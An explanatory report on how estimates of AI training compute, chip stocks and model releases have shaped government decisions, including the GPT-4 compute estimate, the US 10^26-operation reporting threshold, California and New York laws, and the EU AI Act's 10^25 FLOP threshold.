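# How data on AI chips, computing power and model releases have been used in government decisions

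## What AI ecosystem data are, and how to tell whether they changed a decision

AI ecosystem data are figures on the artificial intelligence sector as a whole. They cover the computing power companies use to train their models, the number and location of the specialised chips used for training, and models' release dates. Governments cite these figures when they write export rules for chips, decide which models should be subject to extra legal requirements, fund public supercomputers and commission scientific reports on AI.

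A citation does not prove that a figure influenced a decision. One official may change course because of an estimate, while another may decide first and then ask an adviser to find a number, and the two published texts can look much the same. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how analysts produce the numbers, how wrong the numbers can be, and some of what political scientists have learned about how officials use evidence.

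### Training compute and the GPT-4 estimate

During training, a computer processes examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. FLOPS means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of the chips.

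The totals are very large and go out of date quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. At that rate, a two-year-old figure for the largest model is about one seventeenth of the current one. The trend is an average, though, and single companies depart from it. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this partly to a shift of effort into post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

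When developers publish a model's size and the amount of data they trained it on, outsiders can simply count the operations. For most language models the usual shortcut is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to methods from a research institute that keeps public databases on AI, this is the preferred route, because it needs no guess about how efficiently the hardware ran. Many leading developers do not publish those details, and then the hardware is the way in:

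training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical utilisation for large training runs.

For some models, the computing power used in training can be calculated from reported figures without guesswork. According to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the developers of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, reported 1,161,261 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 at 150 trillion operations per second per chip, a utilisation of 48 per cent. Multiplying the chip-hours by the speed gives about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

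GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a harder case and a more important one, since people constantly use it as a yardstick for other models. OpenAI published none of the inputs. The numbers in circulation seem to go back largely to SemiAnalysis, a subscription newsletter on the chip industry, where Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they had gathered information "from many sources". Their figures sat behind a paywall, but Longport (2023), an investors' news feed, passed them on: around 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, at a utilisation of 32 per cent or somewhat more, for a total of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cottier and colleagues list the chip's peak speed as 312 trillion (3.12 × 10¹⁴) operations per second on 16-bit numbers. With 95 days as the midpoint and one third as the utilisation, the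 steps are these:

- 95 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.2 million seconds
- 25,000 chips × 8.2 million seconds = 2.05 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.05 × 10¹¹ × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS = 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if every chip had run at full speed throughout
- 6.4 × 10²⁵ × ⅓ = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at the same 2.1 × 10²⁵.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in one changes the total by the same factor, and errors in two multiply. If the real number of chips was half the reported number, the real total is half the estimate. The same applies to the days, the chip speed and the utilisation.

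| Inputs | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 25,000 chips, 95 days, utilisation ⅓ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 37,500 chips (half as many again) | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 20,000 chips | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 12,500 chips (half) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 12,500 chips and utilisation of one sixth (both halved) | 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The row with 20,000 chips comes from *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), which SemiAnalysis published a year after the first article. It gives the GPT-4 cluster as about 20,000 chips, with the same 90 to 100 days and the same total of 2.15 × 10²⁵. These figures imply utilisation of about 42 per cent, which is still within the normal range, so both versions are possible. But the chip count changed by a fifth while the total stayed the same, which suggests that SemiAnalysis got the total from another source, perhaps a count of operations, and calculated utilisation from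 it. If so, the hardware calculation shows that the figures are consistent but adds little independent evidence for the total.

Cottier and colleagues treat their estimates of chip-hours, the first two inputs multiplied together, as accurate to within a factor of three. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it expects the true value to be within a factor of 3 nine times in ten, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. Its guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because it relies on secondhand reporting. Epoch AI's researchers have also used a narrower range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ for GPT-4, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs*. 2 × 10²⁵ seems a fair central guess, but these ranges are too wide for a second digit to be meaningful.

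The GPT-4 figure covers only the final training run. Developers also use computing power for experiments, smaller trial models and failed runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the whole GPT-4 project would have taken about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Two laws can therefore treat the same model differently, even when nobody disputes the facts, if only one of them counts experiments.

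The training compute of later models is no easier to estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI could only narrow the size of the training cluster to between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, partly by using satellite images of a site in Arizona, and the length of training to between 90 and 165 days. Multiplying the high ends of these ranges gives more than four times as many chip-days as multiplying the low ends. When analysts lack even this much information, they fit a curve to the test scores of models with known training compute and read off the compute that a given score implies. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

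Widely used estimates also become inputs to other estimates. In a short analysis for Epoch AI, Lee (2025) calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. If the estimate for GPT-4 were off by a factor of two, the figure of 23 would be off by the same factor.

### Chip stocks

A chip stock is the number of AI chips that a country or company holds at a given date. A raw count is a poor measure of computing power because chips differ so much in speed. Broadcom, which ships Google's TPU chips, delivered about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, while the computing power shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. By this measure, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales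 Data Explorer* put the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million. United States export rules use their own unit of chip speed, Total Processing Performance.

Nvidia does not publish a running count of each chip it sells, so analysts estimate one from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for Nvidia starts with the AI chip revenue that the company reports every quarter, splits it between chip models with the help of Nvidia's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. For the second quarter of 2022, the data file that accompanies Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists 226,324 A100 chips, with a range from 173,378 to 293,623, at $12,000 each, or $2.7 billion in all. The A100 has a little under a third of the H100's speed, so these chips count as 71,362 H100-equivalents.

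The price is the weak point in this estimate. Cottier and colleagues found A100s on sale for $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022. At $15,000 each, the same $2.7 billion would have bought only about 181,000 chips. Epoch AI has one outside check, Nvidia's public statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million Blackwell-generation chips through October 2025. That statement can be used to check the total for all customers, but not how many chips ended up in a particular country, which is what governments most often ask.

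A second reason that location is harder to estimate than quantity is that a chip's owner is often not its user. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers rent, and a company in one country can rent chips located in another. Estimates of use draw on developers' disclosures about electricity supply, financial filings and analysts' work, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers only five companies, all American or American-owned. Epoch AI combines customs records with figures on domestic production to estimate how many chips are in each country, but customs records will not show the true destination of smuggled chips.

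The H100-equivalent also hides differences between chips because it compares peak speed. A chip that cannot move data in and out fast enough will spend much of its time idle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* makes this point about Huawei's Ascend 910B, which had about a third of the H100's speed at about a third of the price and so looked equally good value on operations alone. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index for running finished models that adds memory and communication between chips. On that index, capacity for AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while operations per second had grown 2.6 times. An official could therefore cite a credible figure for either faster or slower growth in the same chips.

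### Model releases

Release data list which models came out, when, from whom, and whether they are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. These details are easy to collect for a single famous model, but deciding which models belong on the list takes judgement. In 2024, Epoch AI's database held 796 "notable" models. According to Cottier and colleagues, a model qualified if it set a new best result on a recognised test, or had 1,000 academic citations, a million monthly users or comparable historical importance.

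Finding large models takes more investigation. Epoch AI checked recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top scorers on public leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. By mid-2025 it had found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 22 that its staff believed to be smaller but could not rule out. It chose not to count adapted versions of the same large model separately. The search misses models that companies keep for their own use. Forecasts of how fast such counts will grow are disputed.

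### Who produces the figures

Epoch AI has come up so often because its databases are free, documented and broad. By its own count they cover more than 3,700 models, and they include specifications for more than 180 AI chips. But Epoch AI is an outside estimator, and for companies that disclose little, it relies on the same press reports and analysts as everyone else. If an official finds the same figure in Epoch AI's data and in a newsletter, both may have taken it from the same source.

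Market analysts such as SemiAnalysis sell to investors and the industry. They often have the most detailed numbers but seldom name their sources. Company filings are more reliable, because listed companies face penalties for misstating revenue, but they report revenue by line of business, so anyone using them has to convert those figures into numbers of chips.

The Top500 list, which is older than all of these, has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by their speed in solving a standard set of equations. Owners submit their own results, and many companies with large AI clusters submit none. The missing clusters can be very large. According to Patel and Nishball, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs about 150 megawatts of power for its equipment, while El Capitan, the largest machine at an American national laboratory, needs about 30. A minister who compares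 countries by their places on the Top500 is therefore mostly comparing the supercomputers of universities, laboratories and weather services.

Governments can collect data that outsiders cannot. A company that applies for an export licence must tell the licensing office what it wants to sell, how much of it and to whom, and a law can require developers to report large training runs. Officials rarely publish these records in detail. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that the United Kingdom had no such system. It argued that a government relying on outsiders sees only what commercial interests and developers' priorities allow, and gave OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 as an example. It recommended that the government require disclosure of compute and ask leading laboratories to tell it when they begin large training runs. It compared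 this with inflation, which governments measure for themselves before using it to set policy.

### How officials use evidence

Political scientists call it instrumental use when an official has a question, looks for research, weighs it and applies it. For about fifty years they have pointed out that this seldom happens so neatly. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the attention instrumental use still gets at the expense of slower and less visible effects.

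The best-known account of those effects comes from Carol Weiss, who had worked extensively with the United States government. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) distinguished seven meanings of the use of social science in policy, from direct problem-solving to political ammunition. The most relevant here is enlightenment, which others call conceptual use. Research changes how officials see a problem, what they consider normal or alarming, and which options occur to them, without anyone acting on a particular study. In a 1977 article, Weiss wrote that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to problems. Conaway, who has worked on bringing education research and policy closer together, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. For example, a civil servant might see a chart of training compute rising fourfold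 every year, come to think of AI as urgent, and two years later hurriedly draft a bill that doesn't mention the chart.

Christina Boswell describes the use of research for reasons other than its content as symbolic. In *The political functions of expert knowledge*, Boswell (2008) distinguishes two forms. An organisation can draw on experts to look competent and so strengthen its claim to money or authority, which she calls the legitimising function. Or it can use them to back a position it already holds in a political fight, which she calls the substantiating function. In European immigration policy, she found that policymakers are just as likely to value expertise for these reasons as for its help in making better policy. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Boswell (2020) suggested in *The return of the expert* that the British government was also using scientific advice as an insurance policy,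 so that the scientists would take the blame if things went wrong.

All of this applies to compute figures too. Citing a precise-looking number with an exponent helps an official look competent. Credible estimates of the same quantity can also differ by a factor of two or three, so an official with a position to defend can usually find one that supports it.

Researchers differ on how much influence counts as use. *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization* records that some evaluation researchers have counted it as use when a decision-maker takes in the results, even if they affect neither decisions nor opinions. Landry instead treats use as a ladder that rises from transmission through cognition, reference, effort and influence to application. A citation counts as reference, the third of these six stages. The top stages matter most for judging a government decision, but it is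 hard to tell from public documents whether anyone reached them.

### Four questions and three grades

Four questions get at this, and a reader can put them to any decision.

1. **Do the officials cite the data in the decision document?** A named source with a number is better evidence than a general remark that AI is growing fast. A citation alone leaves open whether the use was instrumental or symbolic.
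2. **Did the data exist before the choice?** If analysts published the estimate after ministers had announced the policy, it cannot have moved them, unless they saw a draft.
3. **Would another figure have changed the choice?** This is the hardest question and the one that carries most weight. It needs a limit, since an absurd enough number would change anything. The fair test is another figure that informed people at the time found believable.
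4. **Who selected the data?** An agency that takes the central value from an independent series is in a different position from one that commissions its own estimate, or accepts one from a company that sells the chips in question.

The GPT-4 estimate shows how to approach question 3. Suppose officials want a rule to cover models of GPT-4's size and larger, and set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The best estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule covers it. If one input to the estimate is really half its reported value, GPT-4 is still barely covered, but if two are, it isn't. A modest correction to the estimate could therefore have moved the threshold. Now suppose officials want to leave GPT-4 out and set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate would have to be almost five times too low before they needed to reconsider, so they could have written the same rule with any of several different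 estimates.

Direct evidence on question 3 is rare. Officials sometimes publish a calculation that uses the figure, so readers can try another value. In other cases, a draft changes after a new estimate appears, or a government revises a rule and cites updated data as the reason.

The answers sort decisions into three grades. Use is *decisive* when the data were available before the choice and a different figure would have led to a different choice. It is *supporting* when officials had chosen the direction for other reasons and the data shaped the size, form or timing of what they did. It is *decorative* when officials cite data for a choice they had already made, or would have made with other figures. Question 1 does not determine the grade, because an uncited figure can be decisive and a cited one decorative. Question 4 does not determine it either, but it affects how much to trust the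 answer to question 3, because officials who searched for a number that fitted would have kept searching if the number had been different. The right entry is "cannot be determined" when the public record does not establish the timing, or gives no hint of what officials would have done with another figure.

The four questions work poorly for conceptual use. A chart that alarmed a ministry two years before the bill may have had more effect than any figure in the bill, but someone applying the questions will usually miss it unless an official describes it afterwards.

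That is part of a more general bias. Anyone who works from published documents misses the telephone call to a chip analyst, the company briefing and the classified assessment, and so understates how much data mattered. But officials also add citations after deciding, for the reasons Boswell describes, and a reader who takes those footnotes at face value will overstate how much data mattered. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out, and their weight differs from one field to another. Export controls on chips involve secret intelligence work, so hidden use is probably the larger problem there. Plans for national supercomputers come with speeches and glossy documents, so their footnotes deserve more suspicion.

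## The United States reporting threshold of 10^26 operations

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was almost five times the usual estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, the strongest public model at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by the end of that year California and New York had both adopted the same threshold in law.

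### What the order required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These are broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, how they protected the training process and the finished model against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously.

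That definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Time magazine that experts did not know how to say which models were dangerous enough. The order therefore left the technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to update them regularly, and set interim limits in the meantime:

- 10²⁶ operations for models in general
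- 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins
- 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster, if its machines stood in one data centre and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second

Anyone who owned or acquired a computing cluster above the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained a model on it. The order also used this limit together with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide when American cloud companies should report a foreign customer's training run.

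A cluster at the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second would take eleven and a half days to reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations, or about 35 days at a realistic utilisation of one third. It would contain roughly 100,000 H100 chips and be about thirteen times as fast as the 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. Both limits were well above what developers were known to have used.

The order only required companies to inform the government. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, said it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed the safety tests.

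### Where the number came from

The order gives no reason or data source for the 10²⁶ threshold. The closest thing to an official explanation is a second-hand account in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023). According to Scharre, who attended a White House briefing on the order, an administration official said the threshold was set so that current models would fall below it and the next generation of leading models would probably exceed it.

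*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on how to regulate the most capable models, had already used 10²⁶ FLOP as its example of a simple threshold in July 2023. It also suggested exempting every model below that line. No broadly capable model yet appeared dangerous enough to need regulation, it argued, so a limit above all existing models would cover only the unknown ones. Developers could also work out in advance whether a planned training run would cross it. A footnote, partly based on Epoch AI's figures for operations per dollar, put the price of 10²⁶ FLOP at nearly $100 million or more, so any developer that crossed the line could afford to comply. The paper presented the threshold as one option among several and made no firm recommendation. Nothing on the public record shows that White House staff took the number from the paper, but the match in both number and reasoning makes some connection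 likely.

Officials had the same public information as everyone else about the computing power used to train GPT-4. Henshall cited Epoch AI's estimate, and Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, which called the new threshold arbitrary, gave a rumoured figure of the same size. Both figures seem to come largely from SemiAnalysis. OpenAI may have told officials more in private. If it did not, the White House set the threshold partly on the basis of the kind of leaked estimate that the reporting system was meant to replace.

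The official's account can be used to test how much the estimate mattered. It requires GPT-4 to fall below the limit and its successor to land above it. The first condition holds for all but the very top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4. If a new generation uses ten times the compute of the last, the second condition holds for any GPT-4 figure above 10²⁵, the bottom of that range. If the increase is larger, even lower figures would meet the second condition.

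Forecasts of growth also mattered, because the second condition is about models that nobody had trained yet. At the fourfold yearly growth that Henshall took from Epoch AI, a model at the threshold would have arrived in spring 2024, a little over a year after GPT-4. Heim and Koessler (2024) found in *Training Compute Thresholds* that no developer had officially reported one by July 2024. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was probably above the threshold. Estimates of its cluster size and training time give a range of 1.0 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming one-third utilisation. The trend was about right, though developers took somewhat longer than it implied.

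Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describe the US threshold as a decision to regulate only models above the current frontier. They argue that a regulator should pick 10²⁶ if it thinks no existing model has worrying capabilities, and a lower number if it thinks GPT-4 already deserves scrutiny. That choice depends on a judgement about danger, which a better estimate of GPT-4's compute would not have settled. European legislators set a threshold ten times lower when the same estimates were available.

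The threshold for biological models seems to have been set on a different basis. At 10²³ operations, it is about 200 times lower than the estimate for GPT-4, and Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that one existing model was already thought to exceed it. They doubted that compute was a good measure of risk for specialised biological tools, where the quality of the training data matters much more. No official explanation of the threshold is known, so it cannot be determined what part data on computing power and existing models played in setting it.

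The grade for the general limit is *supporting*. Estimates of the computing power used to train existing models were available beforehand and determined the limit's order of magnitude. Without them, nobody could have known whether 10²⁴ or 10²⁸ operations was above the frontier. But the administration had other reasons for wanting reports on future models, and no plausible correction to the GPT-4 estimate, short of the top of its range, would have changed the limit. This grade's weakness is that it relies on one official's remark, reported by someone who heard it.

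### The Commerce Department's count of companies

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would notify the Bureau every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, that they planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer its questions.

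The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and clarified some points the order had left vague. It would count one multiplication followed by one addition as two operations, and would treat fine-tuning, a form of post-training, as part of training. The Bureau also raised the network speed used to define a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey.

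The Bureau also estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the limits for models and clusters, but gave no method. It could have drawn on the answers to its January survey, though this is a guess. If so, it presumably knew the number more exactly, and the rules on confidential business information may explain the vague range. The only outside source in the passage is an Epoch AI article from April 2024, *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*. The Bureau cited it for the neighbouring claim that the limit on training compute was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models in use.

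The count of zero to 15 companies appears in the certification that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses. Without that certification, American agencies must analyse a new rule's effect on small businesses. The count did not determine the threshold, which the order had fixed eleven months earlier. There is also no sign that the Bureau used it to estimate paperwork, which it put separately at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together. The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the President collect information about the industries on which national defence depends. The Bureau justified using the Act partly by arguing that the government needed to find out how many companies were developing such models, so the count was a provisional estimate of a number the rule was supposed to establish.

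A different company estimate would not have changed the certification. The Bureau took small businesses to be those with at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. By the estimate in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a single run at the threshold would cost about twice that revenue in compute alone. Even if the true count had been 40 companies, all of them would have been large or richly funded. The company estimate and the citation of Epoch AI beside it are both graded *decorative*. Neither was misleading, but the conclusion the Bureau needed to support was already obvious from the cost of the hardware.

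The figure of "at most 15 companies" is a rough upper bound from the proposal's routine small-business analysis, not a government measurement of the frontier AI industry. People cited it more widely than that purpose justified because the proposal's readers had few other official numbers.

The Bureau never put the quarterly system into force. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal, based on a copy from November 2024. Trump revoked the underlying order early in his second term, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

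### Compute as a proxy for risk

Critics had attacked the number from the start. Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, argued in a paper of July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a stand-in for risk. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press report from that September, set out her view next to others. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face thought the measure had been chosen in good faith but was going out of date, since developers were getting more out of smaller models. He also pointed out that a modest model with many users may do more harm than a huge one with few. The investor Ben Horowitz worried about the opposite error, that the limit would burden a large model built to cure cancer. (The report itself gives the limit as 10²⁶ operations *per second*, which confuses the size of a training run with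 the speed of a computer. A machine that fast would have been a million times over the order's limit for clusters.)

Heim and Koessler, the most thorough defenders of compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the harm it may cause. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability every year. Changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A fivefold gain would bring a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 to the equivalent of 10²⁶ operations, without changing the number its developer had to report.

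Heim and Koessler defend the use of training compute partly because it can be estimated before training starts, when there is no model to test and there are no users to count, and then calculated before release. It costs little to work out, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. It also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold leaves out small developers. On average, models trained with more compute are more capable, and researchers have measured regularities across many models, known as scaling laws, that relate more training compute to lower error. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should be a first filter that determines which developers the regulator looks at, while tests of the finished model should determine what those developers must do. They compare it with the European rule that identifies very large online platforms by their number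 of users, which starts an investigation of a platform's risks without presuming the findings.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing a threshold that selects models for reporting with a judgment that those models are dangerous. Hooker's objection is strong against a law that treats a model as dangerous because it is large, but much weaker against Order 14110, under which a company wrongly caught by the limit would have lost some staff time. Missing a model that should be reported is the more serious error, and the critics are more persuasive on this point because the limit misses more models as methods improve. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned in Henshall's article that companies might also aim for the same performance with compute just under the limit.

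Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main training run, arguing that fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent to the total. OpenAI's shift towards post-training with GPT-5 has since weakened that argument. A limit set between the training compute of GPT-5 and that of GPT-4.5 would have caught only GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

Reported compute is also hard to verify. A cloud provider could check a developer's figure, but that does not mean anyone does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how chips might help enforce such rules, notes that no independent technical mechanism exists for confirming developers' figures. Regulators cannot detect runs that a developer has split up to stay below a limit.

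The federal government has since tried the main alternative, which is to test what models can do. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order telling agencies to build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities and use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (2026) praises this as a sturdier basis for review than Biden's order. Capability tests measure something closer to what officials care about. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, notes a drawback, which is that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model is covered because the criteria are secret. Under the 10²⁶ threshold, a developer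 could tell from its own training plan.

### The number in state law

In August 2024, while Order 14110 was still in force, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering models that both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Frontier AI Regulation* had used the same two figures, but there $100 million was simply the price of that much compute. Wiener defended the 10²⁶ figure by pointing out that the bill would not cover existing models, which developers and others had tested for highly hazardous capabilities. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, writing in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

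A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, with the same compute threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", the phrase in Biden's order. Developers of such models must publish certain information about them and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, more closely resembled the Commerce Department's proposal, and likewise gave integer and floating-point operations as examples of "computational operations". Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

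| Measure | Compute limit | Test beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | none |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | 10²⁶ | training cost above $100 million |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 10²⁶ | compute cost above $100 million |
| SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million |

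The compute threshold stayed at 10²⁶ operations in every row, while the second test changed. In August 2024, no public model had reached 10²⁶, and that was Wiener's entire argument for the threshold. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, GPT-4.5 had probably crossed it. The threshold no longer separated tested models from untested ones, and it could not keep the law's scope narrow for long. The law used a revenue test to spare small companies instead.

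Legislators adapted the threshold when they copied it. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other later changes to a model, which broadens the law's reach and addresses part of the criticism about post-training. In New York, the bill passed in June had a separate clause for distillation, a technique for training a smaller model on a larger one's output. After the veto, Newsom had also asked a group of academics for advice on frontier models. LawAI, a legal research institute, agreed with the group's draft report that thresholds need updating over time, but still defended them, arguing that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is no less arbitrary than one of 66 and governments set speed limits anyway. SB 53 accordingly requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

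There is evidence that people re-examined the idea of a threshold and how to count towards it, but none that anyone recalculated the number. Legislators had good practical reasons to keep it whatever the latest estimates were, since developers already knew it and a shared limit spares them from checking two. The change in the data between 2024 and 2025 also comes close to a natural experiment on whether a different figure would have changed the choice, because the largest models went from below the limit to above it and the limit stayed the same. The grade for the state laws is *decorative*. Confidence is moderate because committee staff may have looked at a newer list of models and decided that a limit which now caught some of them suited their purpose better.

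## Counting models above the European Union's compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American limit. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on the Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art. Whether it still does depends largely on how many models have passed it, and that count has risen quickly.

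### What the presumption means for a company

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that competently performs a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. Article 51 puts such a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because there is no agreed test for this, the Article presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on criteria such as its number of users.

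Under Article 52, a provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, proposed in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) that providers estimate the compute before the main training run starts and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification would give the estimate to two significant digits.

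According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model in this class must test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the risks it might pose across the EU; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. Open-source models in this class lose the exemptions they would otherwise have. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

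A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. According to *EU AI Act*, a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument, which it has broad discretion to reject.

The Act counts "cumulative" compute. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, mentions pre-training (the main training run), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The AI Office's consultation paper left out experiments, smaller test runs and other work done before the main run. The relevant figure for GPT-4 is therefore the estimate for the final run alone, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

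### The origin of 10²⁵

There is little evidence of how negotiators chose the number. Commission officials briefed journalists after the political deal. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* is the main account of what they said. The officials suggested that negotiators had picked the figure to capture the current generation of frontier models. They also claimed that lawmakers had not discussed or considered whether it would apply to any existing model, such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini.

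These two statements are hard to reconcile. Nobody can set a threshold to capture the current generation of models without some idea of how much compute they used, and in late 2023 the public's idea came mostly from the GPT-4 estimate. Perhaps technical staff knew roughly where GPT-4 stood and the politicians never asked. Or perhaps officials did not want to appear to have written a law for two American companies. Even the experts whom the Commission later hired to study the threshold had to infer the reason, writing that it was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting.

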